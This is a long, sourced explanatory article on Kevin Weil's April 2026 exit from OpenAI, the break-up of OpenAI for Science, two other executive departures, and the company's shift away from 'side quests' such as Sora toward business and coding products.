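# Kevin Weil's exit from OpenAI and the break-up of OpenAI for Science

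## Who left OpenAI in April 2026 and what they ran

Three executives at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced on Friday 17 April 2026 that they were leaving. Kevin Weil ran OpenAI for Science, a unit set up to speed up scientific research with AI. Bill Peebles ran Sora, which generates video from written descriptions. Srinivas Narayanan was chief technology officer for the software that OpenAI sells to businesses and governments. As Weil left, OpenAI split up his unit and moved its people and work into other teams.

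OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and was valued at $852 billion, according to Quartz (2026), which also mentioned a possible stock-market listing. According to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*, the company expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, and business customers already brought in more than 40% of its revenue. At the time, OpenAI was shifting its focus to those customers and to coding tools, and closing products that served neither.

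OpenAI's two main halves were its research division, which builds and trains the AI models, and its Applications organisation, which turns them into products. Fidji Simo, previously chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, led Applications from August 2025. Weil worked in both halves, one after the other.

### The three executives

OpenAI (2024) announced on 10 June 2024 that it had appointed Weil as chief product officer and Sarah Friar as chief financial officer. Weil came from Planet Labs, a satellite-imaging company, where he was president for product and business. Earlier he had run product teams at Twitter and Instagram and co-founded Libra, Facebook's cryptocurrency project. The Next Web reports that he joined OpenAI straight from Instagram, omitting his work at Libra and Planet Labs. A speaker's biography on Webex's *Discovery & AI* credits him with leading the teams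 that turned OpenAI's models into ChatGPT, the coding product Codex and the interface that gives outside developers access to the models.

He held that post for a little under fifteen months. On 2 September 2025, Weil (2025) announced OpenAI for Science on X, writing that he was "starting something new inside OpenAI". He had gone to graduate school to become a high-energy physicist and left for start-ups, and he wrote that he felt lucky to combine the two at last. He would also work as an AI researcher "to learn the craft", alongside Sébastien Bubeck, whose OpenAI team produced synthetic training data.

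The move took Weil out of the product organisation. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI acquires Statsig for $1.1B*, reported that his old team, including the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, would now report to Simo. Weil became vice-president of AI for Science in the research division, working closely with the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Simo had started only two weeks before, and her arrival as the new head of products may have left Weil without much of a job. Weil said that her arrival, and the strength of the product and design leaders already there, freed him to go. He wrote this in a public thread launching a new venture, where he was unlikely to say otherwise, so it is weak evidence. He spent about two-thirds of his time at OpenAI on products and only seven and a half months on science.

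Peebles joined OpenAI in 2023, according to Quartz, and led the research behind Sora. The Sora app briefly reached the top of Apple's App Store charts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) noted that he announced his exit a few weeks after OpenAI decided to discontinue the app. By the time the public heard that either Peebles or Weil was leaving, OpenAI had closed or was breaking up what he ran.

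The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* attributed the first two exits to the restructuring but treated Narayanan's as more personal, since he wanted to look after his parents. He had spent three years at OpenAI and had led engineering for ChatGPT and the developer interface. Neowin's *OpenAI acquires Statsig, introduces new leadership changes* reproduces his post of 2 September 2025, the same date as Weil's thread, announcing his promotion to chief technology officer of "B2B Applications" (business-to-business). The new job covered start-ups, large companies and governments, and he reported to Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer. OpenAI wanted to expand its business software, not shut it down.

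### The unit, its products and the superapp

Weil described OpenAI for Science as an attempt to build "the next great scientific instrument", an AI platform that accelerates discovery. He planned to hire a small group of leading academics who were enthusiastic about AI and good at explaining science. They would work with a small group of OpenAI's researchers to show that the models were ready to help with fundamental science.

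OpenAI for Science did gain a product, Prism, a free web application for writing scientific papers with AI. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026), a researcher writes in LaTeX, the typesetting language common in mathematics and physics, while a model with access to the whole draft revises the text, looks for related papers or converts a photographed whiteboard equation into code. OpenAI built Prism from Crixet, an online LaTeX editor it had bought.

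GPT-Rosalind, named after the chemist Rosalind Franklin, is OpenAI's reasoning model for biology and drug discovery. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher among the organisations working with the model. At launch, OpenAI offered it only to business customers in the United States, through a scheme it calls trusted access. An organisation must first pass a review, which requires it to do legitimate research of public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff in a secure environment. OpenAI restricted access because a model good at designing helpful proteins might also help someone design a pathogen.

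The role of Weil's unit in GPT-Rosalind is less clear than coverage of his exit suggests. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI for Science released the model, but OpenAI's launch page mentions neither Weil nor his unit and refers customers to a "dedicated Life Sciences team". Joy Jiao, who led life-sciences research, and Yunyun Wang, who led the life-sciences product, spoke for the model at the press briefing, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Jiao and Wang may well have belonged to OpenAI for Science in April. Still, OpenAI already had a named life-sciences team that could continue elsewhere in the company, which could have limited how much the break-up changed.

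Codex is OpenAI's product for writing software with AI. OpenAI placed it under the Applications side, where Vijaye Raji took charge of engineering for both Codex and ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, 2025). The superapp was OpenAI's planned desktop program combining ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser, Atlas. The Decoder (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI wanted to simplify the experience for users and pool its resources, after a year in which it had released several separate products that did not always catch on.

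When OpenAI split up the science unit, Prism, another of the company's separate products, moved with its staff to the Codex team as part of the superapp plan. The rest of the unit went mainly to other research teams. This separated the unit's product work from its research, the two sides of OpenAI that Weil had moved between in September.

### The reshuffle of 3 April

Two weeks before the departures, OpenAI had rearranged much of its leadership, partly because of illness. Simo told staff in a memo that she was taking several weeks of medical leave because of a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic disorder that makes the heart race when a person stands up. Axios reviewed the memo and listed the changes in *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*.

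Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, took over the product organisation. Lightcap gave up his duties as chief operating officer for a role in "special projects", including a possible joint venture with private equity firms, and would report directly to the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of his former responsibilities went to Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, who had previously run the workplace-messaging company Slack. Dresser was also to oversee business and operations with Friar and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Separately, the chief marketing officer, Kate Rouch, stepped down to recover from cancer, and Gary Briggs, a former chief marketing officer of Meta, filled in.

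This meant that Narayanan's manager had changed jobs. Narayanan told OpenAI's leadership of his decision to leave at about the same time, "at the start of the month", according to his statement quoted in LatestLY (2026). It is not known whether he told them before or after his manager's move, and his family reasons would be enough to explain his departure without any reshuffle.

The reshuffle is less closely linked to Weil, because his unit belonged to research, where Axios listed no changes. But it gave Brockman the product side, including Codex, while he was also temporarily leading work on the superapp, so Prism moved to a part of the company he oversaw. Simo, who in March had told staff not to be distracted by "side quests", was on leave when the break-up became public. She may have decided on it before her leave, or Brockman, Chen or Altman may have decided on it after her leave began.

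The April changes proved lasting. *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Simo moved to a part-time advisory role in July. Lightcap announced in August that he was leaving too, and Fortune (2026) described his exit as part of a series of departures going back to the three in April.

### The sequence, and where accounts disagree

| Date | Event | Source |
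|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2024 | OpenAI appoints Weil chief product officer | OpenAI |
| 2 September 2025 | Weil announces OpenAI for Science and leaves the product job; Narayanan announces his promotion | Weil; Neowin |
| 27 January 2026 | OpenAI launches Prism | OpenAI |
| March 2026 | Simo warns staff against "side quests"; OpenAI announces the end of Sora; details of the superapp plan appear | Axios; Quartz; The Decoder |
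| Start of April 2026 | Narayanan tells OpenAI's leadership that he will leave | LatestLY |
| 3 April 2026 | News of Simo's medical leave and the reshuffle | Axios |
| 15 April 2026 | OpenAI briefs reporters on GPT-Rosalind | Axios |
| 16 April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI |
| 17 April 2026 | Weil, Peebles and Narayanan announce their exits | The Next Web |
| About 24 April 2026 | Narayanan's planned last day | LatestLY |
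| 26 April 2026 | Closing date for the Sora app | The Next Web |

Press accounts differ on several of these dates, most importantly the release of GPT-Rosalind. WIRED put it on Friday, the same day as Weil's exit. But OpenAI's own page dates the release to Thursday, 16 April, and Axios, writing that day, separately reported a briefing on Wednesday and availability on Thursday. OpenAI therefore released a science model, with customers already lined up, the day before the public learned that its science unit was being broken up.

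All three executives announced their departures on Friday 17 April, but headlines saying they all left that day are slightly inaccurate. Weil wrote that it was his last day, while Narayanan was to stay until the end of the following week. The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI CTO Srinivas Narayanan, the IIT Graduate Behind ChatGPT’s Rise, Quits OpenAI* puts his announcement on Saturday, but his post on X is dated Friday. This is probably because Friday afternoon in California is already Saturday in India, where the outlet is based.

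OpenAI for Science lasted seven and a half months, counting from Weil's thread of 2 September 2025. Several outlets say it began in October, probably because of a second round of coverage about a month after the thread, when Alex Lupsasca, a black hole physicist at Vanderbilt University, became one of the first outside scientists to join. The Decoder's *OpenAI builds 'AI for Science' team to advance computational discovery* presented the programme as new at that point, though it noted Weil's earlier post.

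OpenAI announced in March that it would close Sora. The app and website were to run until 26 April, and the version for developers until 24 September. Quartz wrote in April that OpenAI had pulled the app the month before, but the app still worked when Peebles left, nine days before it was due to close.

None of this explains why Weil left. His exit and the end of his unit became public together, which is equally consistent with Weil losing his post in a reorganisation and with OpenAI seeing no reason to keep a separate unit after he had decided to leave. It is also unclear whether OpenAI was giving up on science. It dissolved OpenAI for Science, but a day earlier it had called GPT-Rosalind the beginning of "a long-term commitment".

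## What the executives and OpenAI said in public

WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company* broke the news on Friday 17 April, and Weil posted his explanation on X shortly afterwards. Friday was already his last day, so the leak probably moved his announcement by hours at most. By 1.35 that afternoon in California, Bloomberg Law had a report online covering both Weil and Peebles.

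### Weil's explanation

Weil wrote that it was his last day "as OpenAI for Science is being decentralized into other research teams". He called his time at OpenAI "a mind-expanding two years", in which he went from chief product officer to the research team and started the unit.

Much of the later argument about Weil's exit depends on the word "as", which can mean either "because" or "while". He may have meant that the break-up eliminated his job or left him with one he didn't want, or only that the two things were happening at once. Weil himself put them in the same sentence, so journalists did not invent the link from two events that fell on the same day.

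The sentence does not show whether the break-up or Weil's decision to leave came first. He could also have written it if OpenAI had offered him a senior research post and he had turned it down, or if he had proposed the break-up himself.

Weil's wording fits a little better with the break-up coming first. If his resignation had set off the reorganisation, he would more naturally have announced the resignation and then said what would become of the team. Instead, he presented the break-up as the circumstance in which he was leaving. But a single conjunction is weak evidence, and a departing executive also has a motive to put things this way, since "my unit was reorganised" invites fewer questions than "I had had enough" or "they asked me to go".

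When Weil said "is being decentralized", he also left out who was doing the decentralising. In September he had credited his change of job to OpenAI's product and design leaders and to Simo's arrival, but he named nobody in the lines that the press quoted in April. The tense shows that the break-up was already under way on Friday, and OpenAI could tell WIRED that day which manager would take over Prism's staff. A company rarely settles that overnight, so some people at OpenAI probably knew about the break-up when it released GPT-Rosalind on Thursday.

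The Next Web called "decentralised" a "corporate euphemism for dismantlement". Like Weil, though, it reported that the unit was ending and that its work would continue in other research groups. The word does make the change sound like an expansion of science from one team to many, and Weil gave no detail to support that. Particle News, a news-summary site, attributes the same word to OpenAI. Weil and the company may have agreed on the wording, or the site may have taken it from his post.

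Farewell posts are reliable on dates, which colleagues could easily contradict, and fairly reliable on links the writer chooses to admit. They are poor evidence about disagreements and about jobs offered or refused, because someone leaving on good terms has little to gain from publishing either. They also tend to leave out the writer's plans. Weil announced no new job in the lines WIRED quoted, but six months later he launched a drug-chemistry company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). His farewell does not show whether he already had the company in mind in April.

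### Peebles on exploratory research

Peebles wrote at greater length about how a research lab should work. In a long passage of his note, which Peters reprinted in *OpenAI's former Sora boss is leaving*, Peebles thanked Altman, Chen and two other colleagues for letting his team pursue ideas away from "the company's mainline roadmap". He then argued that "cultivating entropy is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term".

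Peebles was borrowing terms from his own field. Entropy measures disorder or variety. He contrasted it with "mode collapse", a fault in which a model that should generate many kinds of image settles on a few that score well. A laboratory collapses in this sense when it assigns everyone to whatever currently looks most important. It gets better at that work but stops finding the next important thing, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which odd project will matter. He concluded that a laboratory has to protect some work from its main plan. Quartz summarised him as saying that such research needs insulation from a company's core product priorities.

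Peebles gave Sora as his example, crediting it with setting off "a huge amount of investment in video across the industry". The Next Web agreed, though it called Sora a commercial failure. But Sora is only one example, chosen by the person who ran it, and much of that investment went to OpenAI's competitors. The Decoder attributed the closure of the Sora app to a lack of computing capacity. A company short of capacity could accept everything Peebles wrote about Sora's influence and still conclude that it should not be the one to fund it.

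Peebles wrote that Altman "deeply understands" the need for variety, a few weeks after OpenAI had decided to close Sora. This may have been sincere thanks for the years in which OpenAI backed the project, or a polite reminder of a principle that Peebles thought Altman was abandoning. The rest of the note was warm. He wrote that Sora could not have happened anywhere else, and TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI hit by further round of management departures* (2026) adds that he was proud of his team's dedication and stressed the importance of deploying technology responsibly and shaping social norms.

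Weil acknowledged a link between his exit and the reorganisation. In the passages that the press reprinted, Peebles did not say that he was leaving because OpenAI had closed Sora, but that is a reasonable inference, since he praised a freedom that his project had just lost.

### Narayanan's note to his team

Narayanan's departure is the best documented of the three. NewsX (2026) printed his full statement, which he described as a shortened version of a message he had sent to his team earlier that week. He had told OpenAI's leadership at the start of the month that he was leaving.

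Narayanan had therefore made his decision about two weeks earlier, and Friday was at least the third time he had announced it. This weakens any argument based on three executives announcing their exits on the same day. Weil gave no comparable dates, so outsiders can't tell how long he had known he was leaving.

Narayanan wrote that three years at OpenAI had "felt more like ten". He recalled leading the applied engineering team when it was about 40 people on one floor. He said this "felt like the right time to step back" because of the company's recent and upcoming product launches, and that he looked forward to "much-needed time" with his ageing parents in India before deciding what to do next.

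Taken literally, his statement gave the launches as the reason for his timing and his parents as his plan for afterwards. WIRED reported that he was leaving to spend time with his family, and The Decoder that he wanted to take care of his parents, which goes slightly further than what he wrote. The press was probably right about his motive, since people do leave demanding jobs for family, and nothing comparable to the end of Sora or the science unit had happened in his part of the business.

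Narayanan thanked Altman, Brockman and Simo by name, while the passage from Peebles mentions neither Brockman nor Simo. People usually thank the managers they had, and Narayanan worked in Simo's organisation while Peebles came from research. The omission is therefore weak evidence of a grievance, even though Simo had led the campaign against "side quests".

### OpenAI's replies

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the changes to WIRED and said they were part of an effort to unify the company's business and product strategy. OpenAI would close Prism as a separate application and move its team of roughly ten people under Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex. It planned to build Prism's features into the Codex desktop application, which it hoped to turn into an "everything app".

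WIRED wrote that OpenAI was "sunsetting" Prism, while Quartz, citing Bloomberg, mentioned only the move to the Codex team. Both reports were accurate, though the difference makes Prism's fate sound more uncertain than it was. Scientists who used Prism would lose the tool for a time, or at least have to change tools, and the articles gave no date for the Codex version to be ready.

WIRED reported that OpenAI said it was dispersing the unit's employees among its product, research and infrastructure teams. Weil's post had mentioned only research teams. He may have been thinking of the unit's scientists and researchers, whose work was closest to his own.

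The wish to unify products explains what happened to Prism well enough, but much less about what happened to the researchers, who were not a product and already belonged to the research division. OpenAI gave another reason for moving them. According to Quartz, the spokesperson described the move as folding the unit's work directly into the groups that develop models, products and infrastructure. Particle News summarized the purpose as bringing the science work closer to those groups.

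OpenAI defended the break-up by saying that science would gain from moving closer to the main roadmap. On the same day, Peebles argued nearly the opposite, that exploratory work survives by keeping its distance from that roadmap. He was writing about Sora, but his argument also applies to Weil's unit.

OpenAI's position has some merit. If a biologist's main contribution is to find where a model reasons badly about biology, it helps to sit with the people who train the model, because a separate unit has to persuade them to act on what it finds. But a biologist on a model-training team works to that team's priorities, and OpenAI no longer has a vice-president whose whole job is to argue for science when computing capacity runs short. Whether the benefit outweighs the drawback depends on how OpenAI divides its staff and computing power, and the spokesperson gave no figures for either.

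The spokesperson also repeated that OpenAI was committed to accelerating scientific discovery and called it one of the clearest ways AI can benefit humanity. Almost any company would have said this whether it was reorganising its science work or winding it down, so the statement is very weak evidence. The confirmation about Prism is much stronger evidence, because OpenAI had nothing to gain by admitting it was closing an application it had launched less than three months earlier.

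OpenAI explained what would happen to Weil's unit but left him to speak about his own departure. Neither WIRED nor Quartz reported any explanation from the company for why he was leaving.

### How journalists connected the three exits

WIRED introduced the departures of Peebles and Narayanan with the words "Unrelated to Weil's news". Its reporter Max Zeff then described Weil's and Peebles's exits as symptoms of a "focus era" at OpenAI, and Narayanan's as personal. The two accounts can both be true, because Weil and Peebles could have decided independently to leave in response to the same change of strategy.

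Other outlets grouped the departures differently. TechCrunch put Weil and Peebles together under a headline about side quests. Bloomberg also named both in its headline, but tied the news more loosely to a "recent string of departures" during a reorganisation of OpenAI's products. It wrote that Weil was "stepping down", which suggests he chose to leave, though newspapers also use the phrase for people who had no choice. Quartz presented all three exits, including Narayanan's, alongside the closing of side projects. The Decoder was more careful and wrote that Weil's and Peebles's exits "seem tied" to the restructuring.

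The Next Web gave the boldest version, calling the departures "inseparable from the strategic decisions that preceded them" and concluding that the people who built OpenAI increasingly did not want to work there. This contradicts Narayanan's own account. The Next Web also assumed that Weil wanted to leave, but his post is equally consistent with his having wanted to stay.

Several of these articles used the same vague connective as Weil. Quartz wrote that the executives were leaving "as the company continues to shut down side projects", and eWEEK's *Bill Peebles Leaves OpenAI After Sora Shutdown* (2026) said Peebles's departure "comes as" OpenAI pushes products closer to ChatGPT and coding. This wording implies a cause, but the journalists claimed only that the two things happened at about the same time. Such articles are not separate confirmations, because they mostly rely on the same posts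 and spokesperson.

OpenAI had seen a similar group of departures in September 2024, when its chief technology officer Mira Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and vice-president of research Barret Zoph announced on the same day that they were leaving. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman described the changes as amicable and uncoordinated, though he told staff that he would not "pretend it's natural for this one to be so abrupt". Like WIRED's "unrelated", Altman's account rules out a joint walkout but leaves open whether the executives shared a reason for leaving.

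For Altman's view in 2026, WIRED cited a recent blog post in which he wrote that OpenAI was now "a major platform, not a scrappy startup" and had to operate more predictably. He was not writing about Weil, but the post suggests that he thought predictability was worth some loss of improvisation. That is hard to square with Peebles's claim that Altman understood the value of entropy.

### Weil's podcast of 10 March

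Weil spoke at greater length about the plans of OpenAI for Science in an interview he recorded on 10 March with Joshua New, director of policy at SeedAI. Accelerate Science Now released it as *EP 15* (2026) on 29 April, twelve days after Weil had left OpenAI and after the unit had been broken up.

Weil sounded as if he expected the work to continue. He called the job a privilege that had brought him "full circle" to physics. "First and foremost, we're an AI research team," he told New, and said the unit had been hiring practising mathematicians, physicists and biologists because people without their training could not push the models as far. He said he could do nowhere near the physics with GPT-5.4 that his colleague Alex Lupsasca could.

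His stated aim was to see "100 scientists win 100 Nobel Prizes using our technology". The unit would probably also attempt some "moonshots" in mathematics, physics, biology or materials science, partly because using its own tools on hard problems would teach it how to improve the tools. He gave no timetable, but the goal of Nobel Prizes suggests a long-term effort.

Weil also explained why he wanted research and product work in one place. He thought a good scientific model was only part of the job, since someone also had to build it into scientists' daily work. Prism did this for writing papers, and he saw "an opportunity" to do the same elsewhere. Thirty-eight days later, OpenAI was closing Prism and sending its staff and the unit's researchers to different teams. This weakened his case for combining scientists with product builders more than his case for employing scientists, who can work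 in any team that trains models.

In the interview, Weil could have stayed vague about the future, but he talked about building more tools and taking on bigger problems. This makes it less likely that he had long planned to leave, or that he knew by 10 March that OpenAI would break up the unit. It does not rule out either, because he was a vice-president representing the company on a policy podcast and would probably not have told New if he knew his unit was in trouble.

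Weil also conceded to New that scientists lacked good software partly because making it is "not a massive industry". He meant this as a reason for OpenAI to step in, but colleagues deciding where to use scarce computing power before a possible stock-market listing could just as easily have seen it as a reason to stop.

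## Leaked remarks, costs and the case that science was a "side quest"

The same week Weil recorded his podcast, Fidji Simo told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was trying to do too many things. Her remarks leaked, and after the April departures several journalists used her phrase "side quests" to explain why OpenAI had broken up its science unit.

### What Simo told staff in March

The Wall Street Journal ran the story on Monday 16 March, quoting remarks its reporters had seen. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business* repeats her warning that OpenAI must not miss its chance by being "distracted by side quests". A side quest is a video-game task that players can skip and still finish the main story. OpenAI's priority was now productivity, "particularly productivity on the business front".

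Simo almost certainly said it, since CNBC had a partial transcript of the meeting and The Information, a technology news site, had its own account. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications* repeats CNBC's finding that she wanted to make ChatGPT a productivity tool and turn its customers into heavier users of computing power. Both CNBC and Peers's *OpenAI, Musk and Focus* date the meeting to the week before the Journal's story, so Weil may have described his plans for more scientific tools within a day or two of hearing this speech.

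PYMNTS and The Decoder reported opposite versions of a remark Simo made at the meeting. She said OpenAI was "very much acting as if it's a code red", the company's term for an internal emergency. According to PYMNTS, she then said, "I don't think necessarily declaring codes for everything makes a ton of sense." The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026) left out the negative and reported her as saying that declaring codes for everything did make sense. PYMNTS is probably right, since "necessarily" would be an odd word to use without the "don't". If so, Simo wanted her staff to hurry but saw no need to declare another formal emergency.

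The Journal also listed some of OpenAI's new ventures from 2025: Sora, the Atlas browser, shopping features for ChatGPT and a hardware device designed with Jony Ive, formerly of Apple. The newspaper supplied this list itself, and in the quotations that other outlets reprinted, Simo didn't call any specific project a side quest, not even Sora. EMARKETER's *OpenAI shifts product focus to business, productivity tools* singled out Atlas as something OpenAI could scale back. The absence of OpenAI for Science from the Journal's list tells us little, because the unit had no product of its own until January 2026.

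OpenAI had not yet decided what to cut. Altman and Mark Chen were still identifying lower-priority work, and staff would learn the results within weeks, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. Chen's involvement matters because Weil's unit was in his division, and Simo could hardly have closed a research group by herself. The break-up became public about five weeks after the meeting, which fits the timetable Simo gave, but almost any reorganisation that spring would have fit it too.

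### Who applied the phrase to science

Journalists soon made their own lists of side quests. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* (2026) named seven two days after the Journal's story, including Sora, humanoid robots and a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The item closest to science was ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that Weil's unit did not run. The list was also a poor guide to what OpenAI would drop, since Tech Brew noted that the adult mode was still going ahead and that Altman seemed to be keeping the hardware plans.

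The analyst Benedict Evans came closer in *22 March 2026* (Evans, 2026), where he included "Medical research!" in a mocking list of OpenAI's scattered bets, next to a browser and a social video app. He was describing how the company looked from outside, and he may have meant ChatGPT Health.

After 17 April the press connected the phrase directly to Weil's unit. The Next Web wrote that "side quests" was the leadership's internal name for "consumer-facing moonshot projects", and discussed the science unit under that heading. The definition does not fit the unit very well, since PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Chief Product Officer to Lead Science Discovery Group* had described it at its launch as an internal research group. Prism, which anyone could use for free, was the exception. By July, 凤凰网's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese news portal's article on departures from OpenAI, listed AI for scientific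 research with video and hardware among the "side tasks" that the company had downgraded or closed.

None of these outlets quotes anyone at OpenAI, named or unnamed, calling OpenAI for Science a side quest. The phrase came from inside the company, but outsiders applied it to science, so the claim that OpenAI closed its science unit as a side quest is their interpretation, not a leak. They may still be right, since the Journal printed only parts of what Simo said, and a reporter choosing between examples would pick a famous video app over a small research group.

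Altman and Brockman discussed the cuts in a podcast interview published within days of Weil's exit. Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* lists the end of Sora and of a planned social network among the topics, but not the science unit. According to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter*, Altman praised Brockman for asking of each new project, "Is this the most important thing?" Brockman boasted that OpenAI's AI had just solved a long-standing problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and might have found a connection between different fields of mathematics.

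Brockman probably would not have chosen that example if he thought science was a distraction. However, The AI Corner credits the proof to GPT-5.4 Pro, a general-purpose model. An executive delighted with the result could conclude from it that OpenAI didn't need a separate science unit, because its general-purpose models could already do scientific work.

### From the code red to the superapp

OpenAI had already tried to narrow its focus that winter. In early December 2025, Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff, calling it "a critical time for ChatGPT", according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*. OpenAI would delay other projects, including advertising, and improve ChatGPT. Google was then the main threat because its latest Gemini model had just topped the public rankings. Lightcap, then chief operating officer, said on stage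 that the order was "quite refreshing" for a company "doing a bazillion things".

Altman treated such alarms as routine. He said there had been another earlier in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek emerged as a competitor. He predicted in Fortune (2025) that there would be one or two a year "for a long time".

The December code red evidently did not stop science products. OpenAI launched Prism on 27 January, about eight weeks after the memo. It also introduced the advertising it had said it would delay. Either the code red was short, or OpenAI's leaders did not consider Prism one of the projects holding ChatGPT back.

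The March plan went further because it changed how OpenAI organised its products. In a memo about the superapp, reported by the Journal and quoted by Neowin, Simo wrote that OpenAI had been "spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks". A stack is the software beneath an application, such as its accounts, servers and connections to the model, and each separate product needs engineers to maintain its own. Simo wrote that this fragmentation was slowing the company down and making it harder to reach the quality it wanted.

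Simo, who was due to bring the combined program to customers, confirmed the plan on X on 19 March. In a post that TechSpot reproduced, she wrote that companies go through "phases of exploration and phases of refocus" and should double down when a new bet such as Codex starts to work.

OpenAI built the new program around Codex, a tool for programmers with far fewer users than ChatGPT, because Codex had become an agent. An agent carries out a task of many steps by itself, opening files, running commands and checking the results. Much office work also involves tasks with many steps. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told Heath (*Inside OpenAI's super app plan*, 2026) that he expected the change AI had brought to programming to reach all knowledge work within six months. Alexander Embiricos, who led the product, wanted to bring the agent to ChatGPT's 900 million users without making them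 choose between modes.

Codex was also growing fast. Simo said in March that it had more than two million weekly users, roughly four times as many as in January. Most of them still used it to write software, and The Decoder thought other tasks probably made up only a few per cent of its use. OpenAI was therefore betting on what Codex might become. The changes also took longer than the March reports suggested, since in June Fortune (2026) still described the main ones as weeks away.

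Prism fits this plan better than most products. A LaTeX paper is a folder of text files that a program compiles into a finished document, much as a compiler turns source code into software. An agent that can edit code, run it and fix the errors can do nearly the same for a manuscript. Moving Prism to the Codex team therefore made technical sense, regardless of how important OpenAI considered it.

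Atlas was on the press lists of side quests, but it was also one of the three parts of the superapp. The Decoder, citing The Information, described Prism and Atlas as apps that OpenAI was bundling into the same program. OpenAI could evidently decide that a product was not worth running separately and still want its features.

### Anthropic, computing power and the share offering

Simo told staff that the success of Anthropic, the rival behind the Claude models, should be a "wake-up call". Anthropic had pursued fewer projects than OpenAI. It stayed out of image and video generation and sold mainly to programmers and businesses, through its coding agent Claude Code and Cowork, a version for office work. In April The Next Web put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $30 billion and OpenAI's at a little over $25 billion, and estimated that Anthropic spent about a quarter as much as OpenAI on training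 models.

Annualised revenue projects a recent period's revenue over a full year, so it makes a fast-growing company look bigger. But Anthropic's lead later widened. By the end of July its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, while OpenAI's had recently passed $40 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner*. Simo's alarm in March was reasonable. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Tech Brew that business customers bring "larger, and predictable revenue" and that the return on coding tools is easier to see.

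OpenAI was also short of computing power. In the April interview, Altman described the company's business as buying or renting computing power and reselling it at a margin, and he thought demand was practically unlimited. If so, any chip OpenAI used for a free product could have served a paying customer instead. Current and former employees told the Journal that OpenAI often moved computing power between teams at short notice, which would make it hard for any small group to plan long experiments.

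Running models for users cost OpenAI $8.4 billion in 2025, and Sacra, which researches private companies, gives a projection of $14.1 billion for 2026. Revenue was also rising, reaching $5.7 billion in the first quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* credited Codex with boosting that total, an early sign that the change of focus was working.

Outside estimates of OpenAI's longer-term losses varied widely:

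- In January Fortune (2026) cited the bank HSBC, which expected a gap of $207 billion by 2030 between the money OpenAI would bring in and what it needed to spend.
- Deutsche Bank projected losses of $143 billion between 2024 and 2029, in a Business Insider article that Daring Fireball's *Business Insider Profiles Fidji Simo, OpenAI’s ‘CEO of Applications’* quotes. OpenAI called the figure incorrect.
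- A person familiar with OpenAI's accounts told Business Insider that the company's own projections were in line with reports that it would burn through $111 billion in cash by 2030.

The banks' estimates cover different years and measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. Under all of them, OpenAI would need outside money for years. It raised $110 billion in February from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and the round eventually reached $122 billion.

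OpenAI hoped to raise more money by selling shares to the public. By late January it was holding informal talks with banks and hiring finance staff for a listing as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) interpreted the March cuts as preparation for this. Consumer products used a lot of power, lost money, and brought lawsuits and complaints that a company would rather not explain to investors. The offering was delayed. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, and in August Friar told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner.

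OpenAI was not trying to cut its overall spending, though. It expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to ThePrint. By September, the Financial Times was reporting that OpenAI projected a cumulative cash outflow of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Sacra. The company was moving resources towards work it expected to make money, so it could drop a project even if that project cost very little.

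### Why OpenAI closed Sora

Sora is the clearest example of a project that OpenAI cut under this policy. On 24 March, less than two weeks after Simo's speech became public, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company would close the app, which had been out for about six months.

People had quickly lost interest in Sora. Monthly downloads peaked at about five million in October 2025, according to data from the market-research firm Sensor Tower cited in MediaPost's *OpenAI Prepares For IPO*. They fell 36% in January and another 31% in February, to less than half of December's level. The Journal reported that daily users peaked at about a million and then dropped below 500,000.

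The best-known figure about Sora, that it cost $1 million a day, comes from a single unnamed source. In a passage that Kotaku quotes, the Journal said this source estimated that Sora was "losing roughly a million dollars a day". Other outlets reported the loss as an operating cost or a computing bill, but the loss would equal the cost only if Sora had earned nothing. OpenAI has not published its own figure.

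If the estimate is right, Sora was losing about $365 million a year. It had fewer than 500,000 daily users, so it was losing more than $2 a day on each of them. The annual loss was less than 3% of the $14 billion that OpenAI expected to lose in 2026, so closing Sora could not do much for the company's overall finances.

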